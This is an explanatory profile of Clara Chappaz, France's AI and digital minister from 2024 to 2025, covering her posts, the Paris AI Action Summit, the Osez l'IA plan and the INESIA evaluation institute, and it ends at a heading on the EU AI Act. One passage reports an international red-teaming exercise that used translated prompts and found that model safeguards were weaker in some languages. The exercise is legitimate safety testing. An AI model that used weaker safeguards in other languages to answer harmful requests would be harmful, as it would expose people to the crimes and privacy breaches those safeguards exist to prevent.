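# Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI and digital affairs, 2024 to 2025

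## Who is Clara Chappaz, and what offices has she held?

Clara Chappaz (born 14 June 1989) is a French technology executive turned public official. In September 2024 she became the first member of a French government with artificial intelligence in her title, and she held the AI and digital portfolio under two prime ministers until 5 October 2025. While she held the post, France hosted the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris in February 2025, and launched INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security. Chappaz also joined the public debate over the European Union's new AI law. After leaving the post, she served as France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI. She has advised President Emmanuel Macron since the summer of 2026.

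### From online retail to La French Tech

Before entering government, Chappaz worked in business, mostly in online clothing sales. She studied at ESSEC, a French business school, and in 2015 took a management post at Zalora, an online fashion retailer in South-East Asia. Davies reports in *France appoints first AI minister amid political unrest* that she also holds an MBA from Harvard Business School and created Lullaby, a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. The dates that follow come from her February 2025 declaration of interests to the HATVP, the French authority that checks public officials for conflicts of interest. She was commercial director of Vestiaire Collective, a site for second-hand luxury clothing, from February 2019 to September 2021. From November 2021 until she entered the government, she directed the Mission French Tech and was paid by the economy ministry. She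 declared no elected office.

The Mission French Tech runs La French Tech, the government's programme for supporting start-ups. Chappaz's best-known measure there was a voluntary "parity pact". Start-ups that signed it promised to give women at least 20% of their board seats by 2025, and to train all their managers on diversity, discrimination and harassment. Davies reported that more than 700 start-ups had signed by the time she left. The deadline fell after her departure, and the number of signatories doesn't show how many boards reached 20%.

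### Two ranks, two ministries

Junior members of a French government each work under a full minister. The lowest rank is secretary of state, and the next is minister delegate.

Chappaz began as the lowest-ranked member of Michel Barnier's government. The decree of 21 September 2024 in the Journal officiel (2024), the state's gazette, lists her last, as secretary of state for AI and digital affairs under the minister for higher education and research. Her predecessor had worked under the economy minister.

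Philippe Latombe, a centrist member of the National Assembly, objected to the change in a written question of 8 October 2024, *Périmètre du portefeuille du secrétariat d'État chargé de l'IA et du numérique*. He criticised both the place at the end of the list and the move to the research ministry, which he thought drastically narrowed what Chappaz could do. He also worried that naming AI first in the title, when it is one part of digital policy, suggested that cybersecurity and digital sovereignty would come after. He did not want a simple return to the economy ministry, noting that experts had criticised that arrangement too and had called for a full ministry.

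The National Assembly voted out Barnier's government in December 2024. The decree of 23 December in the Journal officiel (2024) formed François Bayrou's government and made Chappaz minister delegate under the economy minister, Eric Lombard. She moved up a rank and returned to the ministry that had employed her at the Mission French Tech. The government did not answer Latombe until 11 March 2025, after the arrangement he disliked had ended. It praised the economy ministry as the place where digital and economic policy could fit together, but did not defend the earlier choice or address the idea of a full ministry.

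### What she could sign and what others decided

The decree that forms a government gives a junior minister little more than a title, and a second decree defines her responsibilities. Decree no. 2024-1005 of 7 November 2024 defined Chappaz's responsibilities at her first rank, but only after she had been in office for nearly seven weeks. Decree no. 2025-92 of 31 January 2025 defined them at her next rank, which she had then held for more than five weeks.

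Such decrees follow a set form, as two others from the same days show. Under the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Décret no 2024-996 du 7 novembre 2024* (2024), the minister delegate for energy handles her files by delegation from the senior minister and signs in that minister's name. In the Ministère de l’Aménagement du territoire et de la Décentralisation's *Décret no 2025-97 du 31 janvier 2025* (2025), which concerns urban policy, the president acts on a report from the prime minister and the senior minister. Chappaz almost certainly held her authority on the same terms. She could sign measures in her field, but only by delegation from the research minister and later from Lombard, and a delegation of signature leaves the senior minister free to decide a matter himself. Each of her decrees also put state departments at her disposal, according to the HATVP's *Délibération n° 2025-388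 du 16 décembre 2025* (2025).

The reply to Latombe listed her formal responsibilities, which included developing the French digital industry and carrying out public policy on AI, in line with the national strategy and the EU's 2024 AI Act. They also included applying the EU's laws on digital markets, online services and cybersecurity, applying a French online safety law known as SREN, and the government's work against cyberbullying. On 15 October 2024, three weeks before a decree defined her job, she presented a cybersecurity bill to the Council of Ministers, the cabinet meeting chaired by the president.

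Several of the larger levers were in other hands:

- **The national AI strategy.** Macron launched it in 2018. When the government opened a new phase in 2025, Bayrou signed the opening text of the French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025).
- **The state's own computing.** The directorate that draws up the state's digital strategy answered jointly to the prime minister and the minister for public action, according to DINUM's *Note d’organisation de la direction interministérielle du numérique* (2025).
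- **Digital inclusion**, meaning help for people who struggle with online services. The reply to Latombe had her share this policy with colleagues, and the Ministère de l’Aménagement du territoire et de la Décentralisation's *Décret no 2025-25 du 8 janvier 2025* (2025) assigned it to the regional planning minister.
- **Appointments.** In a decree that the French government (2025) issued on 4 September, the prime minister chose the members of the national digital ethics committee. Lombard and Chappaz had the task of carrying the decree out.

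Even before the Paris summit, Chappaz shared the work with Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the event. The two launched a set of AI challenges together, according to the French government press release *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024).

### Osez l'IA

Her largest domestic measure was "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI"), a plan to spread AI through French companies, launched on 1 July 2025. Bayrou and Lombard credit her with it in their forewords to the French government's *Le plan pour diffuser l’IA dans toutes les entreprises* (2025). In her own foreword, she called it the last building block of Macron's 2018 strategy. She argued that France had already funded research and AI companies, and now had to get ordinary firms to use the results. Many hesitated because they did not see what AI could do for them or did not know where to start.

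The plan aimed for all large groups to use AI by 2030, up from 53% at launch. Over the same period, it aimed to raise the share from 13% to 80% among small and medium-sized companies and the mid-sized firms above them, and from 8% to 50% among very small firms. The plan also sought to train 15 million working people by 2030, partly through an online "AI Academy" of courses and tutorials.

For companies that wanted help, the plan announced €200 million of support. It also called for 300 "AI ambassadors", some of them well-known executives, athletes or artists, others local contacts who would visit firms together with chambers of commerce, the public investment bank Bpifrance and the regional branches of La French Tech. The main instruments were these:

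| Instrument | For whom | What the state offered |
|---|---|---|
| Data and AI diagnostic | Small and mid-sized companies with €1 million in yearly sales | 40% of the cost of ten days' work by an expert |
| Guaranteed loans | Companies with large AI adoption projects | A state guarantee on loans of up to several hundred thousand euros |
| Acceleration programme | 100 companies with high potential | 18 months of support, and half of up to €60,000 in development costs |
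| "Pionniers de l'IA" call for projects | Companies with breakthrough technology | €100,000 to €10 million, over up to three years |
| Partnerships with Inria, the national computer science institute | Small and mid-sized companies | The time of public researchers, with ten new partnerships a year |

These instruments alone seem unlikely to achieve the targets. The diagnostics would reach several thousand firms and the acceleration programme a hundred, while the 80% target applied to every small and mid-sized company in the country. Most of the growth would have to come from firms that adopted AI at their own expense, persuaded by the ambassadors, the courses or their competitors.

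Progress towards the targets is also hard to measure because the starting figure and the 2030 goal may not measure the same thing. The 13% starting figure comes from a 2024 survey and, where the plan explains it, means the share of small and medium-sized companies that use a ready-made AI product. Chappaz's foreword defines the 2030 goal as companies having integrated AI into their operations. That could be a much more demanding standard, or a much less demanding one if a single employee's use of a chatbot counts. The definition could change the results greatly, since Lombard's foreword estimates that two in three employees might already be using generative AI daily.

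She left office in October 2025, the month the Academy's website was due and before the acceleration programme was due at the end of that year.

### The AI and Digital Council

On 12 June 2025, three weeks before Osez l'IA, Chappaz announced a new advisory body at VivaTech, the annual technology fair in Paris. According to ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum*, it replaced the National Digital Council, created in 2011. The new body's co-chairs were Bouverot, who had just worked on the summit, and Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the national cybersecurity agency.

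A decree of 4 September 2025 then gave the new body its legal basis by amending the old council's rules. The body studies the effects of digital technology and AI on society and the economy, advises the government, and helps prepare French positions for European and international talks. The government may consult it on draft laws, but ministers do not have to follow its advice. According to the French AI and Digital Council's *The AI and Digital Council*, it has 15 members besides the co-chairs: eight experts, four members of parliament, and one representative each from three other advisory bodies. They serve unpaid for two years and must meet at least three times a year.

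The English page of the Council (CIANum) places it "under the authority of" the minister for AI, which suggests control. The French wording in its statement of intent is milder and means roughly "attached to". The minister can refer questions to the Council, and her priorities help shape its yearly programme. Its permanent staff work inside a directorate of the economy ministry. Chappaz could announce the Council but not choose its members. The prime minister, then Bayrou, names the experts and the co-chairs, and the presidents of the two chambers name the parliamentarians. The order appointing the members is dated 8 September 2025, the day the National Assembly voted Bayrou's government out.

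### After the ministry

Chappaz left office on 5 October 2025, when the next prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, presented his first government and gave the portfolio to Naïma Moutchou. That government resigned the next day. The decree of 12 October in the Journal officiel (2025) named Anne Le Hénanff minister delegate for AI and digital affairs under the economy minister, the same rank and ministry as in Chappaz's second appointment. Molierac (2026) reports in *Souveraineté et emplois* that Le Hénanff still held the post in November 2026, when she defended the government's AI strategy before the Senate.

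A decree of 10 December 2025 appointed Chappaz ambassador for digital affairs and AI. The post is at the foreign ministry and covers a subject rather than a country. Its holder represents France in international discussions on matters such as internet governance, cybersecurity and AI, arguing for the government's positions but not setting them.

She had another plan as well. On 7 November, a month after leaving the government, she had asked the HATVP to rule on a one-person consulting company called "ysia", which would advise companies and public bodies on strategy, innovation, communication and much else. Former ministers need this clearance for paid work in a company during the three years after they leave, because French law punishes those who go to work for firms they supervised or contracted with in office. The penalty is up to three years in prison and a €200,000 fine. On 16 December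 the HATVP found the plan compatible with her former offices, on four conditions:

- She may not work for, advise or invest in any company on which she took such decisions as a minister in the previous three years, or in companies closely tied to one.
- She may not sell services to the state departments she had at her disposal. The ban runs to 23 December 2027 for those of her first post and to 5 October 2028 for those of her second.
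- She may not lobby or otherwise approach those departments on business until the same dates.
- She may not approach former government colleagues or members of her own ministerial staff who still hold public office, for three years after they stopped working together.

The HATVP also invited her to consult it before she took on any client in AI or digital technology within three years. Most of the obvious clients for an adviser with her background are in those fields. The HATVP found no risk of foreign influence. It did not examine whether she could run the company while serving as ambassador, which the law leaves to her superiors in the civil service. The conditions concern only the private activity she had described, so they do not restrict a return to public service.

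That return came within the year. On 24 July 2026, the newspaper Les Echos reported that she was joining Macron's staff, according to Satellifacts' *Clara Chappaz* (2026), a press digest. On 24 August, the Council of Ministers appointed the diplomat Adrien Abecassis to succeed her as ambassador, on the foreign minister's proposal, according to Satellifacts' *Adrien Abecassis* (2026). Chappaz's new title is adviser for attractiveness (France's appeal to investors and talent), digital affairs and AI. She took over the portfolios of two previous advisers, Victoire Vandeville and Claire Vernet-Garnier. FW.MEDIA's *L'ELYSEE, VIGINUM, SANOFI, SPORE.BIO, CAILABS* (2026) describes her remit as promoting French technology companies, digital sovereignty and the protection of minors on online platforms. A presidential adviser cannot sign decrees or direct departments. Her post also depends on Macron,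 whose term ends in May 2027.

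## What part did she play in the Paris AI Action Summit?

As the minister responsible for AI at the time, Chappaz presented the summit to the press beforehand, announced part of the investment policy that went with it, and answered for the results in parliament. She did not run the summit, which President Macron hosted at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and co-chaired with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Bouverot, Macron's envoy, coordinated the preparation.

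### Who did what

Some of the work began before Chappaz joined the government in September 2024. A working group on AI governance met for seven months before the summit, so it must have started by July 2024. Its co-chairs were Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry and Henri Verdier, who was then France's ambassador for digital affairs, the post Chappaz later took. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* lists 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups as members of the group.

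Other members of the government also contributed to the programme. The culture minister, Rachida Dati, organised a cultural weekend, and Laurent Marcangeli, the minister for public action, presented a plan for AI in public services. Bruno Bonnell, who ran the state investment plan France 2030, unveiled the results of 35 AI challenges, according to the French government's *France 2030 : découvrez les résultats des 35 défis « Convergence IA »* (2025). These appear to be the challenges Chappaz and Bouverot had launched the previous autumn.

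Chappaz's part was more public. Maddyness, a start-up news site, described her as the government's official representative for the summit. In mid-January she announced some of the guests, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral AI. She gave the summit three aims:

- **Society and culture.** Half of French people had doubts about AI, she said, and the summit could show them what it might bring.
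- **Business.** French companies would meet researchers, heads of state and possible customers, with more than 3,000 participants expected at a Business Day on 11 February.
- **Diplomacy.** She wanted other countries, particularly in the Global South, to support the French and European idea of an AI that serves everyone and that a few companies do not control.

She also travelled abroad for the third aim, and later told deputies that researchers, entrepreneurs and members of governments she had met there before the summit wanted to join the French approach. She did not name the countries. French Tech Journal reported that she announced in the days before the opening that France had 35 "ready-to-use" sites for data centres, covering about 1,200 hectares. At the summit she held talks with foreign counterparts. She linked those talks to her campaign for a European security certificate for cloud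 services when she answered a deputy that week, as recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*.

"Host minister" therefore fits her portfolio and public role but overstates her authority. Macron issued the invitation and chaired the summit, and Bouverot was responsible for preparing it. When Chappaz referred to "the Paris summit that we co-chaired" in the Fondation France-Asie's 2026 *Interview Nouveaux Regards with Clara Chappaz*, "we" can only have meant France.

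### Sixty signatures, and two refusals

The summit's declaration has 60 signatories: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The official French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), lists them, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same list in English.

Other counts of the signatories circulated, partly because the president's office changed the list. The first version, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), had 73 numbered entries. It listed Estonia twice, left out Cambodia and included 15 organisations, from the United Nations to the AI company Hugging Face. When the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee heard Chappaz on 18 March 2025, Laetitia Saint-Paul, who chaired the session, spoke of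 about sixty signatory countries, while the deputy Céline Calvez said that more than a hundred had signed. The declaration uses the phrase "over 100 countries" for those whose participants came to Paris, not for the signatories.

The text covers civilian uses of AI only. It sets out six priorities:

1. wider access to AI
2. AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe
3. innovation without market concentration
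4. good effects on work
5. sustainability
6. international coordination

The Paris AI declaration imposes no duties on companies. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders welcomed the declaration's mention of information integrity but complained that it lacked concrete measures.

China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not, Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. The United States gave no immediate reason. The closest it came was Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". A British government spokesperson said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions of national security,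 according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The prime minister's spokesperson said that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest, Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters.

At the March hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025), Chappaz called the summit an immense success and said that France could be pleased with the diplomatic result despite the two refusals. She said that Britain had worked hard on the preparation and that the dialogue was continuing. She described Paris as "only a first step" and said France wanted to win Britain over.

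Her optimism about Britain had some basis, since it signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. But she did not respond to the reasons the British government had given. She expressed no similar hope about the United States, and responded to Vance's speech by saying that companies wishing to grow in Europe must follow European rules.

She also made the declaration sound stronger than it is. She told the committee that the declaration aimed to regulate the use of algorithms in sensitive fields. The text contains no such passage and doesn't mention algorithms. Its references to ethics and transparency are statements of principle.

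Compared with the declaration of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the Paris text looks more like a diplomatic success by the number of signatories than by which countries signed. It had 60 signatories, 32 more than the Bletchley declaration by Reporters Without Borders' count, but many of the added countries have little AI industry. China signed both texts. The United States and Britain, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed at Bletchley but not in Paris.

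### Current AI and the sustainable AI coalition

The summit also launched two organisations, and Chappaz cited both to the committee as results.

Governments, companies and philanthropies jointly fund Current AI, a foundation that pays for open AI models and tools and for projects in the public interest. Chappaz said it started with €400 million, but its launch announcement gave the sum as $400 million, then worth slightly less than €390 million. Both figures fall short of what the French government hoped to raise before the summit, which Maddyness reported as €2.5 billion over five years, including €500 million for 2025.

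The declaration describes what appears to be the same initiative, which it calls a public interest AI "platform and incubator". It lists nine founding members: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. This is the clearest sign that the French pitch to the Global South had worked, since several governments there joined an institution as well as signing the declaration.

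The second body, the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, began with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies. Ten governments, including Britain's, supported it. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) credits the coalition's launch to the ministry, then led by Agnès Pannier-Runacher, and two UN agencies. Chappaz promoted the coalition but did not create it.

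Chappaz told the committee that the coalition for sustainable AI would encourage smaller models and lower energy use, but its founding announcement sets no target for either. The coalition's most concrete reported result is a roadmap for technical standards that would give companies a common way to measure AI's environmental effects. The roadmap is a necessary first step, but it commits Nvidia, Mistral AI and the other corporate members to very little.

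### The €109 billion

Macron announced the summit's largest figure, €109 billion of private investment in French AI infrastructure, mostly data centres. Chappaz defended the figure before the committee, explaining that it included a €50 billion partnership with the United Arab Emirates and projects by the Canadian investor Brookfield and the British company Fluidstack. She said these projects together represented 3 to 4 gigawatts of electrical capacity.

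Her breakdown counted the Emirates' pledge as €50 billion, but French Tech Journal reported a range of €30 billion to €50 billion. If the total included the full €50 billion, as she implied, a pledge of €30 billion would have reduced it to €89 billion.

By the end of 2025 the government had secured, though not necessarily spent, nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion, according to the newspaper La Tribune, cited in the Observatoire des multinationales' *Follow the money*. The Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), which the office of her successor, Anne Le Hénanff, issued on 30 January 2026, is a better guide to physical progress. By then the state had identified 63 suitable sites, and developers had secured 26 of them. Developers were seeking 28.6 gigawatts in all, of which 5.8, about a fifth, had both a site and a commitment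 to connect it to the grid.

These figures combine the summit's projects with later ones, so the share of the €109 billion under way cannot be calculated from them. Five "fast track" sites could each receive more than 700 megawatts within three to four years, which means 2029 at the earliest.

One of the five is Fouju, south-east of Paris, where the Emirati pledge appears to have become a concrete project. The project's partners are the Emirati fund MGX, Nvidia, Mistral AI and Bpifrance. Marquet (2026) gives its planned capacity as 1.4 gigawatts and its cost as between €8 billion and €50 billion. That range is so wide that the investment could shrink a great deal without anyone formally breaking the pledge.

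In mid-2026 the Japanese group SoftBank committed €75 billion to data centres in northern France, €45 billion of it by 2031, according to Maddyness (2026). This is in addition to the €109 billion promised earlier.

At the March hearing, deputies criticised the €109 billion from opposite sides. Christelle D'Intorni, of the right-wing UDR, thought France was doing too little compared with Stargate, the $500 billion American data centre project. Chappaz answered that the two investments were of the same order relative to the size of the countries. On the announced sums, she was right and even understated her case, since Stargate was between four and five times as large as the French total, while the American economy was about nine times as large as the French.

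Arnaud Le Gall, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, said that announcing €109 billion in investment with only a small role for the state was not a strategy. He questioned who would control the projects, since the Emirati fund behind the largest one was also an investor in the American Stargate project, and Mistral AI had allied itself with Microsoft. He asked whether the government had a guarantee that the French and American projects would be kept separate, and who would really own the centres that held French people's data. He proposed starting from the country's economic and social needs instead of competing with American spending.

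Chappaz replied that these were private projects by international investors and that France should look beyond who was paying. She argued that there would be no models without computing power, and that if France turned the money away, it would go elsewhere. She pointed to the public supercomputers Jean-Zay and Alice-Recoque, which serve researchers, and to SecNumCloud, a French security certificate for cloud services that hold sensitive data. She considered Mistral AI's partnership with Microsoft good news because Mistral needed distributors of that size to sell its models.

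Her argument about the need for computing power is strong. France could not have matched the sum from its own budget. For comparison, Alice-Recoque, which France and the EU finance together, was a €300 million project. But Le Gall had asked who would control the machines, and Chappaz offered no guarantee that the projects would be kept apart. SecNumCloud protects data held with a certified provider, but it does not govern who may use a foreign-owned data centre or whose models the owner serves first when capacity is short.

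### Did the summit neglect safety?

Several prominent people in AI safety criticised the summit. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments had commissioned after Bletchley, wrote afterwards that leaders needed to take AI's major risks and their timescale much more seriously, and that the summit had missed the chance to do so. Amodei, one of the guests Chappaz had announced in January, also called it a missed opportunity in a statement on 11 February. He argued that the technology was moving fast and that governments needed to give more urgent attention to its security risks and economic effects.

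Outside observers described the same change in more neutral terms. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called it a move from an exclusive focus on safety to one on "action", meaning the adoption of AI. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* contrasted the earlier summits' emphasis on existential risks with France and the EU's new attention to investment.

Chappaz disagreed. She told the committee that although the event was not called a "Safety summit" like its predecessors, it had made "sécurité" central. The French word covers both safety, meaning the prevention of accidents and loss of control, and security against attackers. She was answering a question about terrorists and organised criminals who use AI, and she ended on the need to fight criminals on equal terms. But she also mentioned the international network of AI safety institutes in that answer,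 so she seems to have meant both.

The declaration gives her little support. In its English version the word "risks" appears once, in a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". The Bletchley declaration had warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models. The Paris text says that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety" and praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on AI safety, but it does not name any danger from advanced models or mention Bengio's report.

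More tellingly, the declaration merely "notes" the commitments that leading AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024. They had promised to publish, in time for the French summit, safety frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. Paris was the natural place to check whether they had done so.

The programme offers more support for her case. The topics Maddyness listed beforehand included "AI risks and challenges", trustworthy AI, and cybersecurity and disinformation. Singh and Verdier's working group included safety frameworks in its survey of AI governance, one of the 35 challenges produced a ranking of the safety of AI systems, and France had launched INESIA ten days before the opening. But according to the Civic Tech Field Guide, trust in AI was only one of five official themes, alongside the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance.

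Safety was part of the Paris summit but not central to it, least of all in the text that governments signed. Britain, which had hosted the first summit, refused to sign and gave the text's weakness on national security as one reason. Chappaz still hoped to win Britain over.

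## What is INESIA, and what was her part in creating it?

INESIA brings together four French public bodies to test AI systems. It serves as France's AI safety institute, the usual term for a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Chappaz inaugurated it on 31 January 2025. The four bodies had already been working together for more than a year, so she did more to launch and defend INESIA than to design it.

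### Four members, two supervisors

INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot employ anyone or sign a contract in its own name. The SGDSN, which coordinates defence and security policy for the prime minister, steers it with the DGE, the economy ministry's directorate for business. INESIA's members do the research and testing.

| Member | What it is | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | The national cybersecurity agency, part of the SGDSN | Knowledge of how attackers break into or manipulate systems |
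| Inria | The national computer science institute | Research on new test methods, and links to university teams |
| LNE | The national testing laboratory | Long experience of measuring how well AI systems work |
| PEReN | The economy ministry's expert unit on digital regulation | Technical help for regulators |

The laboratory has tested AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotic systems, according to LNE (2025). Many of those systems must have been narrow, because general-purpose chatbots were rare before late 2022. That experience is more useful for designing fair, repeatable tests than for finding out whether a model could assist a serious cyberattack, a subject ANSSI knows more about.

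LNE lists three missions for INESIA: evaluating the reliability and performance of models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, gave a slightly different list in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025). His list starts with a national research programme on evaluation, led by Inria, and also includes supporting the regulator and comparing AI systems, with new benchmarks (standard tests) where none existed, for example in French. He did not list securing advanced models as a separate mission, though it is the main work of most other AI safety institutes.

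Le Voyer considered the link to the EU AI Act the major difference between INESIA and those institutes. INESIA is to supply metrics and test protocols for the duties in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which cover robustness, cybersecurity and transparency, among other things. Its work therefore includes ordinary AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications, as well as the most advanced models, such as a new one from OpenAI.

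This gives INESIA a practical use that a pure research institute might lack, since companies and regulators will need agreed ways to check compliance. But it also spreads the same experts over a very wide field, and work on hiring software leaves them less time for advanced models.

### Who decided on it?

France had made commitments on AI safety before Chappaz entered the government in September 2024. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes around the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Inria agreed to work with the British institute in February 2024, and that May, at the Seoul summit, France and other governments promised to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, went further and called for a French AI authority.

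The members had also begun to organise themselves. Inria already had separate agreements with LNE, PEReN and ANSSI, some several years old. Le Voyer said around the time of the summit that the four had been working on evaluation for over a year, which puts the start in early 2024 at the latest, when Chappaz was still running the Mission French Tech.

In November 2024, two months after Chappaz took office, ten founding members set up an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. France was one of them, although it had no institute of that name. The creation of INESIA gave France, already a member, an institute to represent it in the network, but LNE presented it as the moment when France joined.

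Chappaz's own part is easier to establish for the launch than for the decision:

- **The launch.** LNE names her as the person who inaugurated the institute, though it gives her old rank of secretary of state.
- **The design.** Le Voyer says INESIA was launched under the direction of the DGE and the SGDSN. The DGE belonged to the ministry where she served, but the SGDSN answered to the prime minister, so she could not have settled the arrangement alone.
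- **Her formal powers.** The decree setting out her new responsibilities bears the same date as the launch, so the preparatory work came before it.

There is no sign that the idea for INESIA or its structure came from Chappaz. In parliament she said "we" had wanted a pragmatic approach, but "we" could mean the whole government. She may have influenced the timing, since launching it just before the summit gave France something to show its guests.

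INESIA was also more modest than the body the Institut Montaigne had in mind, at least if "authority" has its usual French meaning of a body that can make its own decisions. INESIA can advise a regulator, but it cannot fine a company or keep a model off the market.

### The argument for pooling

Chappaz explained the choice at the committee hearing of 18 March 2025, after Christelle D'Intorni asked what resources INESIA would have and whether France would end up with "a small observatory" too weak to counter the great powers' information warfare.

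According to the Assemblée nationale record, Chappaz answered that the government had chosen to combine the strengths of existing institutes, such as Inria, to avoid adding another structure and its cost. These institutes could already assess models' transparency, their compliance with the AI Act and their security, including for the state's core functions. They could also help commercial testers judge how well deployed models performed. She added that INESIA was part of an international effort by AI safety institutes to share good practice.

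There were good reasons to form a partnership rather than a new agency. Specialists in testing AI are scarce, and a new agency would probably have recruited some of its first staff from the same four bodies. It would also have needed premises, managers and a legal basis before it tested anything. A partnership could start at once, and several of the working relationships already existed.

However, pooling saves money on administration, which is not the main cost of testing advanced AI. Testing requires skilled people and a great deal of computing power, and putting four bodies under one name does not provide either. Chappaz argued for the new data centres on the grounds that models depend on computing power, and the same is true of testing them.

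Each member also has other priorities and its own superiors, and INESIA cannot hire a team to work only on AI safety. LNE's position is particularly awkward because it supports the regulator through INESIA while offering companies its own services for meeting the AI Act's requirements. LNE can do both if it keeps the two roles apart, which a separate institute would not have had to do.

Chappaz did not answer the question about resources. She gave no budget or staff numbers, and the cost she mentioned was the one the government had avoided. D'Intorni weakened her own position by warning in the same speech against using AI as a pretext for uncontrolled public spending, which made it harder to complain that INESIA was cheap.

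D'Intorni's comparison with information warfare was also slightly misplaced. INESIA's listed missions concern the testing of AI systems, so its influence on propaganda campaigns is a poor measure of its success. France already had a service for detecting foreign manipulation online, Viginum, which is attached to the SGDSN but is not a member of INESIA. Chappaz blurred the distinction later in the hearing when she named Viginum and INESIA together as sources of expertise against the malicious use of AI. D'Intorni's question about INESIA's resources applies equally to testing.

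### What resources does it have?

Neither LNE's account of the launch nor Le Voyer's gives a budget or a headcount. LNE says only that France 2030 supports INESIA. Because INESIA has no legal personality, its money and staff come through its members, which makes it hard for parliament to see how much the state spends on it.

The closest figure is the €13.5 million from France 2030 for a research programme on AI evaluation, which Inria launched in September 2026. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) describes the programme's purpose as assessing the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. This appears to be the national research programme that Le Voyer had listed among INESIA's missions. If so, it started almost 20 months after the institute's launch.

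Britain's institute, by contrast, grew out of a government taskforce that received £100 million in 2023. It changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. It is part of a ministry, but it recruits researchers to test advanced models and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025.

The British starting sum was more than eight times Inria's €13.5 million. The real gap is probably smaller, because the French figure leaves out the salaries and equipment that ANSSI, LNE and PEReN pay for from their own budgets. The two sums also cover different activities and periods. Even so, Britain has a dedicated team, while France relies on people employed elsewhere for part of their time, and nobody outside the state can easily tell how much.

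ANSSI, a member of INESIA, was in heavy demand to assess products containing AI when it invited bids in the summer of 2026 for an outside review of its approach to future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). Seeking a second opinion is sensible in a young field, but doing so a year and a half after INESIA's launch suggests that ANSSI had not yet settled how to do these evaluations.

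### What has it produced?

The earliest results came out around the summit and drew on work that had begun before the launch. Through INESIA, Inria contributed to a report on the cybersecurity risks of AI. It also worked with LNE, the government's AI coordination team, the national supercomputing agency GENCI and the company Hugging Face to prepare a public ranking of language models by their performance in French. One of the tests used questions from the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving exam.

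The ranking was needed because most standard tests are in English, and a model that does well on them may do worse in French. It can help a school or company choose a model, but it measures only ability, so a high score is not evidence that a model is safe.

Joint tests with other countries were closer to the usual work of an AI safety institute. Inria said the aim was for several countries to run the same benchmarks on a set of models and interpret the results together, for instance on cultural bias. In one exercise, France and other members of the international network tested two openly available models in ten languages, including French. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts to see whether the models would help with crimes or reveal private information, and whether their safeguards could be bypassed. Singapore's institute published the results in June 2025.

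The strength of the safeguards varied by language and by type of harm. This finding is especially useful for France, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may refuse it less firmly in French. The testers also found that AI systems used to grade the answers were less reliable in some languages than in others, so people still had to check the grading. No single institute could easily have reached these results alone, and they support Chappaz's case for cooperation better than anything she cited in March.

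INESIA published a first batch of its own work on 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after its launch. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presented this as France's attempt to gain influence in AI safety despite being far behind the United States and China in building models. Chappaz had left the ministry 14 months earlier.

### A network without "safety" in its name

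In December 2025, the network that France helped to found dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its title and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

France had no need to rename anything, because INESIA's title already put evaluation first and its members had described their task from the beginning as producing metrics, methods and test protocols. The new name suits a body like LNE, which specializes in measurement, at least as well as the old one did.

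The change of name does not by itself show that the members test for fewer dangers. Governments can agree on measurement even when they disagree about how serious the risks are, which may help keep the United States involved. But a network devoted to measurement can do its job without anyone deciding which results should stop a model's release. INESIA has no power to make that decision in France.

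## What has she argued about AI regulation, the EU AI Act and safety?

In her speeches and hearings of 2025, Chappaz defended the EU AI Act as a law that regulates the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. That is only partly true of the law the EU adopted. She also wanted France to apply the law in a way that would let French companies keep up with American and Chinese ones. Most of the duties that France itself would have had to apply had not taken effect when she left office.

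### How the Act works

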